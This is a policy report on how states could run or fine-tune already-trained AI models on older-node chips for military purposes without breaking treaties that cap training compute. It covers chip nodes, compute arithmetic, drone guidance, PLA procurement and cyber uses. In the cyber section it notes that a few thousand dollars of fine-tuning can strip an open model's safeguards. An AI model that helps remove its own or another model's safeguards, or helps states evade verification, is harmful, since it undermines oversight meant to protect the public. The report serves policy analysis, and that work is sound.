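# Running and fine-tuning AI models on older chips, and what it means for treaties that limit only training

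## What are older-node chips, and how do training, fine-tuning and running a model differ?

Training an AI model takes a great deal of computing, and running it takes comparatively little. Most proposals for international agreements on AI focus on training, and would forbid or monitor runs above a set amount of computing. *Summary* gives the reasoning for this approach. The most capable models tend to be those trained at the largest scale, so training compute is a useful if imperfect measure of capability. *Summary* is an overview of ways to verify such agreements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to more powerful AI.

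A state could sign an agreement of this kind and keep to it, starting no large training runs and letting inspectors count the advanced AI chips in its datacentres. It might also own a factory that makes processors with 28-nanometre technology, which dates from about 2011. Nobody would inspect that factory, because such plants mostly make parts for cars, sensors and household electronics. The state could have the factory make several thousand simple AI processors, connect them to ordinary computer memory, and use them to run a model for its armed forces that a company has already trained and published. What would the state gain by doing this, given that it breaks no rule?

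### Process nodes and where officials draw the lines

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Newer nodes have smaller numbers and fit more transistors, the switches that carry out a chip's arithmetic, into the same area. The length once matched a physical feature of the transistor but no longer does. *Legacy Process Nodes Going Strong*, a survey of older manufacturing in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, treats today's node names only as labels.

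Changes in how transistors are made distinguish nodes better than their names do. Down to 28 nm, and at some firms 22 nm, transistors were planar, meaning flat on the silicon. At 14 nm, most of the industry moved to FinFETs, in which part of the transistor stands up from the surface like a fin. At 7 nm, manufacturers began using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print chip patterns, and by 5 nm the leading ones depended on it.

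Each step down to 28 nm cut the manufacturing cost of a chip by a fifth to a quarter. The savings stopped at about 20 nm, and many products have stayed on older nodes ever since. An executive at the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC told Semiconductor Engineering that 3 nm has two or three customers, 7 nm perhaps five to ten, and 22 or 28 nm dozens or more. Some companies still make parts on equipment over twenty years old. Production at the leading edge is far more concentrated. If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, carries a draft treaty with notes on chip production. According to the notes, most AI chips come from versions of a 5 nm process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, probably in two or three plants, and one company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. Inspectors could plausibly watch that supply chain, but watching every 28 nm production line in the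 world would be a much larger job.

US regulations draw two lines between older and advanced chips, each for a different purpose. One comes from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories on condition that the recipients do not expand production in China and other "countries of concern", with exceptions for "legacy" chips. The regulation in force in June 2026 (eCFR, *Legacy semiconductor*) defines legacy logic as planar chips of the 28 nm generation or older. The definition excludes FinFETs and chips with advanced three-dimensional packaging, such as one die bonded directly to another, so a 28 nm processor with memory stacked on top would not count as legacy. Some commenters asked the government to include every planar variant of the 28 nm generation. It declined because, according to NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a company could have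 used an improved derivative of its 28 nm process for the kind of expansion that Congress wanted to prevent.

US export controls define advanced chips rather than legacy ones. The *Definitions of Terms* of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, classed a logic chip as "advanced-node" in August 2026 if it had non-planar transistors or came from a process of 16/14 nm or less. The node is a practical test because a foundry always knows which process it is running, as the Bureau pointed out in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Customers can misstate how fast a chip will be, and the foundry may be unable to check. A planar 20 nm chip is neither legacy nor advanced under the two official definitions.

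In this report, *mature node* means 28 nm or larger for logic chips, following the CHIPS Act. *Older-node chip* is a wider term for any logic chip made at 12 nm or larger. US export controls class the 16, 14 and 12 nm generation as advanced, but this report counts those chips as older-node because manufacturers were already making them roughly a decade ago without EUV machines. The term covers a wide range of chips, so a good result from a 12 nm chip does not establish what a state could do with 28 nm planar transistors.

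These node names apply only to logic chips. Memory chips are made in separate factories using different processes, and both sets of US rules apply separate tests to them. The CHIPS Act definition, for instance, sets its limit for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, at a feature size of 18 nm. A state could therefore pair 28 nm logic with the latest commodity DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which leading AI chips rely on, is harder to obtain. It is made of stacked DRAM dies placed right next to the logic die. Two or three companies dominate its production, and the notes to the draft treaty list it among the things to monitor.

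Huawei's Ascend processors are not older-node chips, though they often come up in discussions of what China can do without the best factories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the Ascend 950's dies on its N+3 process. N+3 is a 7 nm-class process with 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of Nvidia's newest TSMC-made chips. Teardowns of a Huawei phone processor made on the same process support this classification. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's earlier 7 nm technology, and *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) puts its density on par with that of TSMC's N6.

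Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in 2026. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's strongest Ascend 950 chip is about half as fast. Huawei has a 7 nm process and some high-bandwidth memory, and a state limited to 28 nm logic and ordinary memory would have much less capable chips.

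### From raw data to a working model

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Pre-training produces these weights. Developers start with random weights and feed in text as tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The model predicts the next token, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

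Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an already trained model. DeepSeek first made separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. Each specialist trained on high-quality examples from its field, then went through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. DeepSeek then trained one general model to imitate all the specialists. A state that wanted a model for a single military purpose could stop after training one specialist.

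Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the model processes a prompt (prefill) and generates its answer one token at a time (decode).

Anyone who has a model's weights can run and fine-tune it without repeating the pre-training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and an agreement signed later cannot undo those downloads. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model up to then, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

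V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active per token. The inactive parameters still take up memory because the model may use them for the next token.

### How much arithmetic each stage takes

Most chips that can run AI can also train it, as MIRI notes, so what separates the stages is chiefly the amount of work. Engineers count that work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and use two rules of thumb:

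- Training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens.
- Inference takes about 2 × active parameters for each token.

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each active weight requires per token. Training does the same calculation, then works backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward step takes about twice as much computation as the first calculation, so the factor becomes 6. For a mixture-of-experts model, both formulas use the number of active parameters.

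An example from the European Commission's guidelines on AI models fits the training rule closely. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which matches the rule's result (6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion).

Pre-training V4-Pro takes 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating each token takes 2 × 49 billion, or 9.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The table converts these counts into time on one hypothetical chip that sustains 10 trillion operations per second, around a hundredth of an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision. The fine-tuning row assumes 100 million tokens of examples, as much text as several hundred long books.

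| Job for V4-Pro | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one slow chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | about 31,000 years |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 100 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | about 34 days |
| Writing one answer | 1,000 | 9.8 × 10¹³ | about 10 seconds |

Ten thousand such chips would still need three years for the pre-training, even if they shared the work perfectly. The same chips would have more than enough capacity for inference. If a state wanted to run 10,000 streams, each a continuous line of output for one user or software agent at 10 tokens a second, it would need about 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly the output of a thousand of the slow chips. The streams would have to run continuously for 31 years to use as many operations as the pre-training.

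European regulators already treat fine-tuning as small compared with the original training. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that, under the guidelines' indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of V4-Pro's pre-training compute is about 100,000 times the compute used by the fine-tuning job in the table. Reinforcement learning can take far more compute than training on examples, because the model has to write out all its attempts before they can be graded.

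The formulas leave out attention and memory access, which mostly makes slow chips look faster than they are. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it, and with long documents it can require more operations than the rest of the model. DeepSeek reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token that the company's previous model, V3.2, needed, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. Most of V3.2's work at that length must therefore have been attention. Chips also spend time fetching weights from memory. In decode that often takes longer than the arithmetic, so the ten seconds in the table is a minimum, and a single chip with ordinary memory could be far slower.

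### Three claims behind the worry

The arithmetic makes the state's plan look feasible, but it does not show that the plan is worth much. For the worry to be serious, three claims must all hold:

- **Usefulness:** models that already exist are good enough, as they are or after fine-tuning, to give armed forces something of real value.
- **Feasibility:** older-node chips can run and adapt those models at a speed and cost that a state would accept.
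- **Coverage:** the agreement leaves this activity alone.

The same model has to be both useful and feasible to run, but more useful models generally need more computation. Kimi K3 needs about twice as many operations per token as V4-Pro, which needs nearly four times as many as V4-Flash, a smaller model with 13 billion active parameters. DeepSeek found V4-Flash weaker than V4-Pro on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. A state with poor chips may have to settle for the smaller model, and any argument for military value would then have to be based on what that model can do.

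Negotiators can choose which chips a treaty covers, but current proposals could leave out some older ones. MIRI considers most ordinary processors, and most graphics chips outside datacentres, too weak to need monitoring for now, though it expects states to revise that as algorithms improve. The notes to the draft treaty suggest identifying AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, among other signs. Of these two features, a 28 nm processor with commodity DRAM could have only the matrix circuits.

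## What do armed forces use AI for, and how much computing does each use need?

A network that keeps a drone pointed at a truck may have a few million parameters and run on a computer the size of a credit card. A language model that writes code for cyberattacks may have a trillion or more parameters and need a cabinet of servers. Armed forces use both, so whether older chips are good enough depends on the use.

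How much hardware a job needs depends on the model's size, where it must run, how quickly it must answer and how many copies run at once. Armed forces rarely publish these figures, so the estimates below are based on chips recovered from wreckage, model names in purchasing notices and arithmetic.

| Use | Likely model size | Where it runs | Time allowed | Copies at once | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
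| Target recognition and guidance | Millions of parameters | On the drone or missile | Hundredths of a second per image | One per weapon in flight | Good on chips, weak on software |
| Intelligence analysis, translation, planning, software | Tens of billions to over a trillion | Servers on a closed network | Seconds for a user, hours for bulk work | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Good on purchases, weak on use |
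| Cyber operations | Hundreds of billions to over a trillion | Servers anywhere | Hours to find a flaw, seconds in a live intrusion | Tens to thousands of agents | Good on criminals, weak on armed forces |
| Influence | Tens of billions for text | Servers anywhere | Hours, or seconds in conversation | Up to one per fake account | Poor |
| Weapons research | 32 and 70 billion in one known case, plus physics simulation | Laboratory servers | Hours to days | A few | Poor |

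### Recognition and guidance on drones

Drones are the best-documented military use of AI because both sides in the war in Ukraine collect and examine each other's wreckage. Usually, an operator flies the drone by radio and marks a target on a screen, and software steers only the last stretch of the flight, where jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US think tank, counts this steering, called terminal guidance, among the tasks that need little processing power or memory, along with image recognition and navigation without GPS.

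Autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Some of the manufacturers sell the technology, so the true gain may be smaller. Ukrainian firms get these results with small models trained on small datasets, so that the software fits on small, inexpensive chips. Many start from open-source vision software.

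YOLOv8n is a popular open-source network for finding objects in images. According to its developer, it has 3.2 million parameters and needs about 8.7 billion operations to search one 640-by-640-pixel image. Searching the video from a camera that records 30 images a second therefore takes about 260 billion operations per second. The hypothetical slow chip from the earlier table, which sustains 10 trillion operations per second, could handle almost forty such cameras.

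The frame rate matters because the drone moves between images. Russia's Lancet-3, a small drone that dives onto its target and explodes, flies at about 100 km/h. At 30 images a second, it travels just under a metre between images; at two a second, it travels 14 metres. A chip that is too slow leaves the drone steering by outdated images when steering matters most.

Generating a single stream of text with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 10 tokens a second takes only about four times as much arithmetic as running this detector. But V4-Pro has 500,000 times as many parameters, so it needs far more storage: at least 800 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, compared with a few megabytes for the detector.

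Investigators who take weapons apart normally identify the computer module, and the manufacturer's specifications then give the process node. In the Lancet-3, investigators found a Jetson TX2, according to Faragasso, in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. Jetson is Nvidia's line of small computers for robots and cameras. One of Faragasso's sources also names a Xilinx Zynq, a chip that engineers can rewire through software. Most of the more recent Russian finds contain the later Jetson Orin:

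- In the V2U, an attack drone, the Orin sits inside a Chinese minicomputer called the Leetop A203, as Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reported.
- A Ukrainian general listed an Orin among the parts of the Shahed MS001, an upgraded long-range attack drone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.
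- The S-71 Monochrome is a new air-launched cruise missile. Ukraine's military intelligence service announced in Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) that it had found an Orin there too, and said only that this may indicate the use of AI.

Ukrainian developers often use even simpler hardware. A reporter who visited arms manufacturers and frontline units over 18 months saw autonomy software running on off-the-shelf microcomputers such as the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer (*Ukranian Drones*).

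| Computer | Where it turned up | Process of the main chip | Older-node chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 / Pi 5 | Ukrainian drones (exact model not known) | 28 nm / 16 nm | Yes |
| Xilinx Zynq | Lancet-3 | 28 nm or 16 nm, depending on the family | Yes |
| Nvidia Jetson TX2 | Lancet-3 | 16 nm | Yes |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin | V2U, Shahed MS001, Molniya, S-71 | 8 nm | No |

Older-node chips have therefore already guided weapons in combat. Nvidia rates the TX2 at 1.3 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, about five times what the example detector needs. A Raspberry Pi 4 has no circuits specialised for AI, so its users would have to use smaller images, process fewer per second, or add a separate accelerator.

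The reason the Russians moved to the Orin is less clear. It may have been price and supply, since iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts the V2U's module at $249, and by then the Orin was Nvidia's current product. But the V2U's task is also harder, which may have been a reason too. Ukrainian technicians found no radio-control equipment in it, and in combat V2Us have flown without a link, picked their own targets and used visual markings to coordinate with one another. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concludes from this evidence that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

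Ukrainian developers were more pessimistic about going that far. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) summarises a Kyiv Independent investigation, which found that the limited computing power a small drone can carry, more than the software, prevented full autonomy. A Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 suggests that the difficulty remains. Operators had sent a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, towards a particular petrol station and left it to pick its target there. Its software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded beside it, according to The Insider. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the blast killed three civilians.

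Combat evidence suggests that older chips are enough to keep a drone on a target that a person has chosen. It does not yet show that they are enough for drones that find and choose their own targets, because the known systems of that kind carry 8 nm modules and still make fatal mistakes. Even the hardware evidence is thin in places. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, counted nine Nvidia entries among 6,377 component records in Ukraine's public database. These records don't show how many weapons carry the part, and finding a chip in a missile doesn't show what software ran on it.

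Each drone needs only one small model for guidance, but armed forces use a great many drones. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. For 2025 it wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought, or about a million, according to an analyst's estimate in Breaking Defense (2025). A million guidance chips would still take little factory capacity. A standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer holds about 600 chips of 100 square millimetres. If a fifth of the chips were defective, a million working ones would require 2,100 wafers, or about two days' production at a plant that starts 40,000 wafers a month.

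Drone software also needs regular retraining, because each side changes its decoys and camouflage. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone maker, advertises a system called Mushtra-E that retrains recognition networks on the user's own footage, in versions for airbases, field units and headquarters. CSIS shows that Kronshtadt's products have often fallen short of the company's promises, so Mushtra-E may not work as advertised. Retraining takes little computing. Training YOLOv8n takes roughly three times as many operations per image as running it, so 100 passes over 10,000 images would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 45 minutes on the slow chip.

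### Language models for staff work and intelligence

Purchasing notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, closely match the imagined state that takes an existing model and runs it privately. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, two committees of the US Congress, published a joint report on 20 November 2026. They had set out to study American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, as their press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), explains. They also went through PLA procurement records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes these requests:

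- In October 2024 the military wanted GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu, on an office network where staff could adapt it for local use.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to write software and build AI agents on an internal network with no internet access. Four model families had to work there: DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax.
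- On 2 July it requested DeepSeek or Qwen, running locally, to draft and check medical records and assist with clinical decisions.
- On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed set of computers on which personnel practise attack and defence.

The committees found no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The notices show only what the military wanted to buy, and the two Republican chairmen who led the inquiry were arguing for tighter restrictions on Chinese models. Still, other researchers have found the same pattern. Reuters reviewed PLA tenders from 2025 and found DeepSeek in a dozen and Qwen in one, according to the Taipei Times (2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of documents over six months that asked for tools built on DeepSeek. It adds that the PLA's platform posts about 25,000 notices a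 day, so these requests are a tiny part of the total.

Chinese military units first used DeepSeek in a range of non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), which draws on Hong Kong press coverage. More ambitious requests soon followed. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system that would translate, extract information, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe that request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). Another unit wanted DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), a wider survey by Probasco and the same two analysts, covers thousands of PLA requests from 2023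 and 2024, for functions from communications to targeting.

The requests that IANS describes name model families, so we can't tell from them how much hardware is needed. Qwen models range from ones that fit on a phone to ones with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A clerk could use a small model to summarise a document, while agents that write software would benefit from the largest models.

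Some military claims about where these models can run are wrong. In one Chinese paper that Cheung and Lau cite, researchers argue that DeepSeek can run on drones because it is about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, though OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Experts at a PLA academy reply that DeepSeek's R1 model is too big for small autonomous platforms and prefer V3 as more compact, but both models have 671 billion parameters. At four bits each, those parameters take up about 335 gigabytes, and the $249 Orin module has eight gigabytes of memory. Any DeepSeek model on a small drone would have to be one of the much smaller models the company has trained to imitate R1.

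Full-sized models run on servers. 100 Trust, a private company that has won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, builds its machines mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. China also has large civilian datacentres that the military could use. Strider, a US intelligence company, and SCSP, a US think tank, counted 856 organisations involved in building Chinese AI datacentres and documented links between 88 of them and the PLA, the defence industry or entities under US sanctions (Strider and SCSP, 2025).

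Russia is a better example of a state with little computing power. Under its national AI strategy, it plans to expand domestic capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, so if the planners mean 16-bit arithmetic, one exaflop is the capacity of about 1,000 H100s. Huawei's expected output for 2026 alone is 880 times that. CSIS finds that Russian developers have mostly given up on training large models from scratch and instead adapt foreign open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use.

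Armed forces can also adapt their own models using the outputs of models they cannot download. Chinese military researchers trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This method, called distillation, transfers some of a stronger model's abilities without repeating its pre-training.

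Ukraine is the clearest example of AI's benefits in intelligence work. A tool called Griselda extracts information from group chats and intercepted Russian communications, and another, Zvook, uses acoustic sensors to detect threats. CSIS reports that AI replaces 99% of human labour in this kind of sound and text analysis.

The United States works at a larger scale and buys directly from the leading AI laboratories. Project Maven began in 2017 to analyse drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. By February 2026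 it had announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI. The companies do not publish the sizes of these models, and the Pentagon does not publish how many chips run them.

Two rough calculations show how much computing such uses need. An army that intercepted ten million messages a day, at 100 tokens each, would have a billion tokens to read. A 32-billion-parameter model would need 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to read them, which 75 of the slow chips could do in a day, and some results could wait until the next morning. A portal for three million people would need more computing. If one user in a hundred were waiting for an answer at any moment, and V4-Pro wrote 10 tokens a second for each of them, the arithmetic would occupy about 3,000 slow chips. Memory requirements would raise that number considerably.

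### Cyber operations

An AI agent that looks for security flaws reads program code, tries an attack and reads the result, and it may repeat this for hours. Suppose it reads 20 tokens of new material for every token it writes, and writes 10 tokens a second. With V4-Pro it would need about two of the slow chips, and reading would use nearly all of their capacity. A thousand such agents would need about 2,000 chips, whereas counting only the tokens they write would give an estimate of 100. An attacker has to work faster than the defenders respond during a live intrusion, but the search for flaws can often be slower, since a flaw found overnight is just as useful the next day.

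There is better evidence of AI use by criminals and other unidentified attackers than by armed forces. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The Centre judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Existing open models evidently help attackers, but some of the attackers the Centre described rented access to models and needed no chips of their own.

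Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Penetration-testing tools attack a system to find its weaknesses, and they work equally well for a hostile user.

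The committees also describe a stronger open model, Zhipu's newest. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that it could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release five months earlier because of its hacking ability. NIST, the US standards agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The committees conclude that Chinese models no longer lag safely behind American ones in cybersecurity. They also report that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can remove the model's safeguards, a small fine-tuning job that turns a public model into an attack tool.

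It is much harder to tell what armed forces do with such models. The DeepSeek cyber range in the committees' records was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and McFaul and Bresnick found the same two phrases in a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui Province. Neither notice shows that the PLA has carried out a real attack with AI, though a practice range is a sensible place to prepare for one. The committees report, with "moderate confidence", that repeated visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau point to a channel between the company and the bureau. They do not say what the visitors discussed.

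Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, worries more about closed models. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Neither model has public weights, so a state that only downloads models would have to steal these or wait for an open model to match them.

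### Influence and weapons research

Text-based influence operations need little computing. Generating a million 100-token posts a day with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about eight of the slow chips. Replying to people in conversation would need faster responses and more copies of the model running at once, and realistic video would need different models and far more arithmetic. Evidence of military use is scarce. McFaul and Bresnick found one PLA request for a DeepSeek model to work with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems, and earlier research had shown PLA interest in producing deepfakes. Chen accuses hostile forces of using AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in bulk. None of this shows how many people such campaigns reach or whether they change anyone's mind, so there is little basis for estimating their military value.

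Both the models and the chips are publicly known in only one case, which comes from weapons research. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B for a study of how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. The only 70-billion-parameter model under DeepSeek's name at the time was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, so the laboratory apparently wanted to run an adapted American open-weight model on American chips.

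Sixteen H100s are more than those two models need to run. At 16 bits per parameter, their weights total 204 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The laboratory may have wanted faster answers or room for physics simulations. It may also have planned to fine-tune. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 1,120 gigabytes for the weights and the other data that training keeps in memory, just under the 1,280 gigabytes on sixteen H100s.

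Much weapons research is simulation rather than AI, and a chip that suits one may be bad at the other. Simulations of airflow or explosions normally use 64-bit numbers for precision, while language models can use 16 bits or fewer. In July 2025 the PLA requested a server with H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest that the server could help to model weapons. But the H20 performs only about one trillion 64-bit operations per second, while the V100, a 12 nm chip from 2017, performs almost eight trillion. An older-node chip can therefore be faster for traditional weapons physics than a newer one optimised for AI.

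Engineers also use language models as general assistants. According to Cheung and Lau, a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. A few dozen engineers would need little computing, and they could wait for an answer. How much the model helped the team is unknown, and there is almost no public evidence about AI use in nuclear, missile and other secret programmes.

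### The dispute over advanced chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in 2025 that China's armed forces "simply can't rely" on US chips because of the security risk, and that China does not need Nvidia's chips or American technology to build up its military. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China. His opponents mostly favour export controls and want to show that the controls protect something.

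McFaul and Bresnick answer Huang with purchasing records, which include hundreds of PLA requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware, including the H100s and H20s above. The Decoder's *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research* reports, citing the Reuters review, that Chinese military institutions still use Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip under US export restrictions. These findings are evidence against Huang's first claim, because they show that at least some military buyers were willing to rely on American chips despite the risk.

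They are weaker evidence against the second. A laboratory that asks for H100s shows that it prefers them, but it might manage with other chips. Many of the PLA's notices require domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot reveal how many American chips the PLA actually uses. 100 Trust's servers are evidence for Huang because they run on Huawei hardware, so the PLA can buy DeepSeek systems that contain no Nvidia chips.

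The analysts also argue that American-designed chips helped the PLA indirectly, because DeepSeek trained its models on them and the PLA then adopted the models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made a similar argument in *Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He wrote to the US commerce secretary that Nvidia had given technical support for a DeepSeek model that later ended up in PLA systems. This is a reason to restrict chips before a company trains a model, because once the weights are public, it doesn't matter to users which chips produced them.

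Drones complicate both positions. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, but its modules still reach Russian weapons. In CSIS's sample of 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems, American companies supplied 57% of the processors, while China supplied less than 9% of all the components. Russian engineers clearly value these American parts, but the parts are cheap commercial electronics. A small Nvidia Orin module does roughly a hundredth as much arithmetic as one H100, and most of the chip debate concerns large AI datacentres that hold tens of thousands of chips like the H100. Ukrainian teams get useful guidance from a Raspberry Pi, which is even less powerful than an Orin.

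Huang and his critics are mainly arguing about American versus Chinese chips. Huang would be right if the PLA could get enough of Huawei's Ascend chips, but those are made at 7 nm, so they are not older-node chips. In the procurement records, the closest example of military use of older-node chips is a July 2024 request from a PLA unit for time on a supercomputer with either A100s or V100s. The V100 counts as an older-node chip, but its high-bandwidth memory can deliver about 900 gigabytes per second, compared with about 60 for the ordinary memory of the Jetson TX2 in the Lancet.

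## Would an existing or stolen model be good enough?

A state needs a model worth running to make use of its chips. If it cannot pre-train one, it can download open weights, steal a company's private weights, or train a model it already has on the answers of a stronger one. All three options let it avoid the large training run that most proposed agreements would limit.

### Downloading

Copying an open model is the best-documented route because companies publish the weights. The table gives the sizes of five open models from 2026 and the memory each one needs.

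| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek, China) | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB |
| Large 4 (Mistral, France) | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 500 GB |
| Qwen 3.5, larger version (Alibaba, China) | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 199 GB |
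| Qwen 3.5, smaller version (Alibaba, China) | February 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 18 GB |

The total for K3.1 Pro comes from its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. The active count is Kimi K3's, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as K3 with much more post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pre-training). K3 divides most of its weights into 896 blocks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Mistral's active count comes from Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

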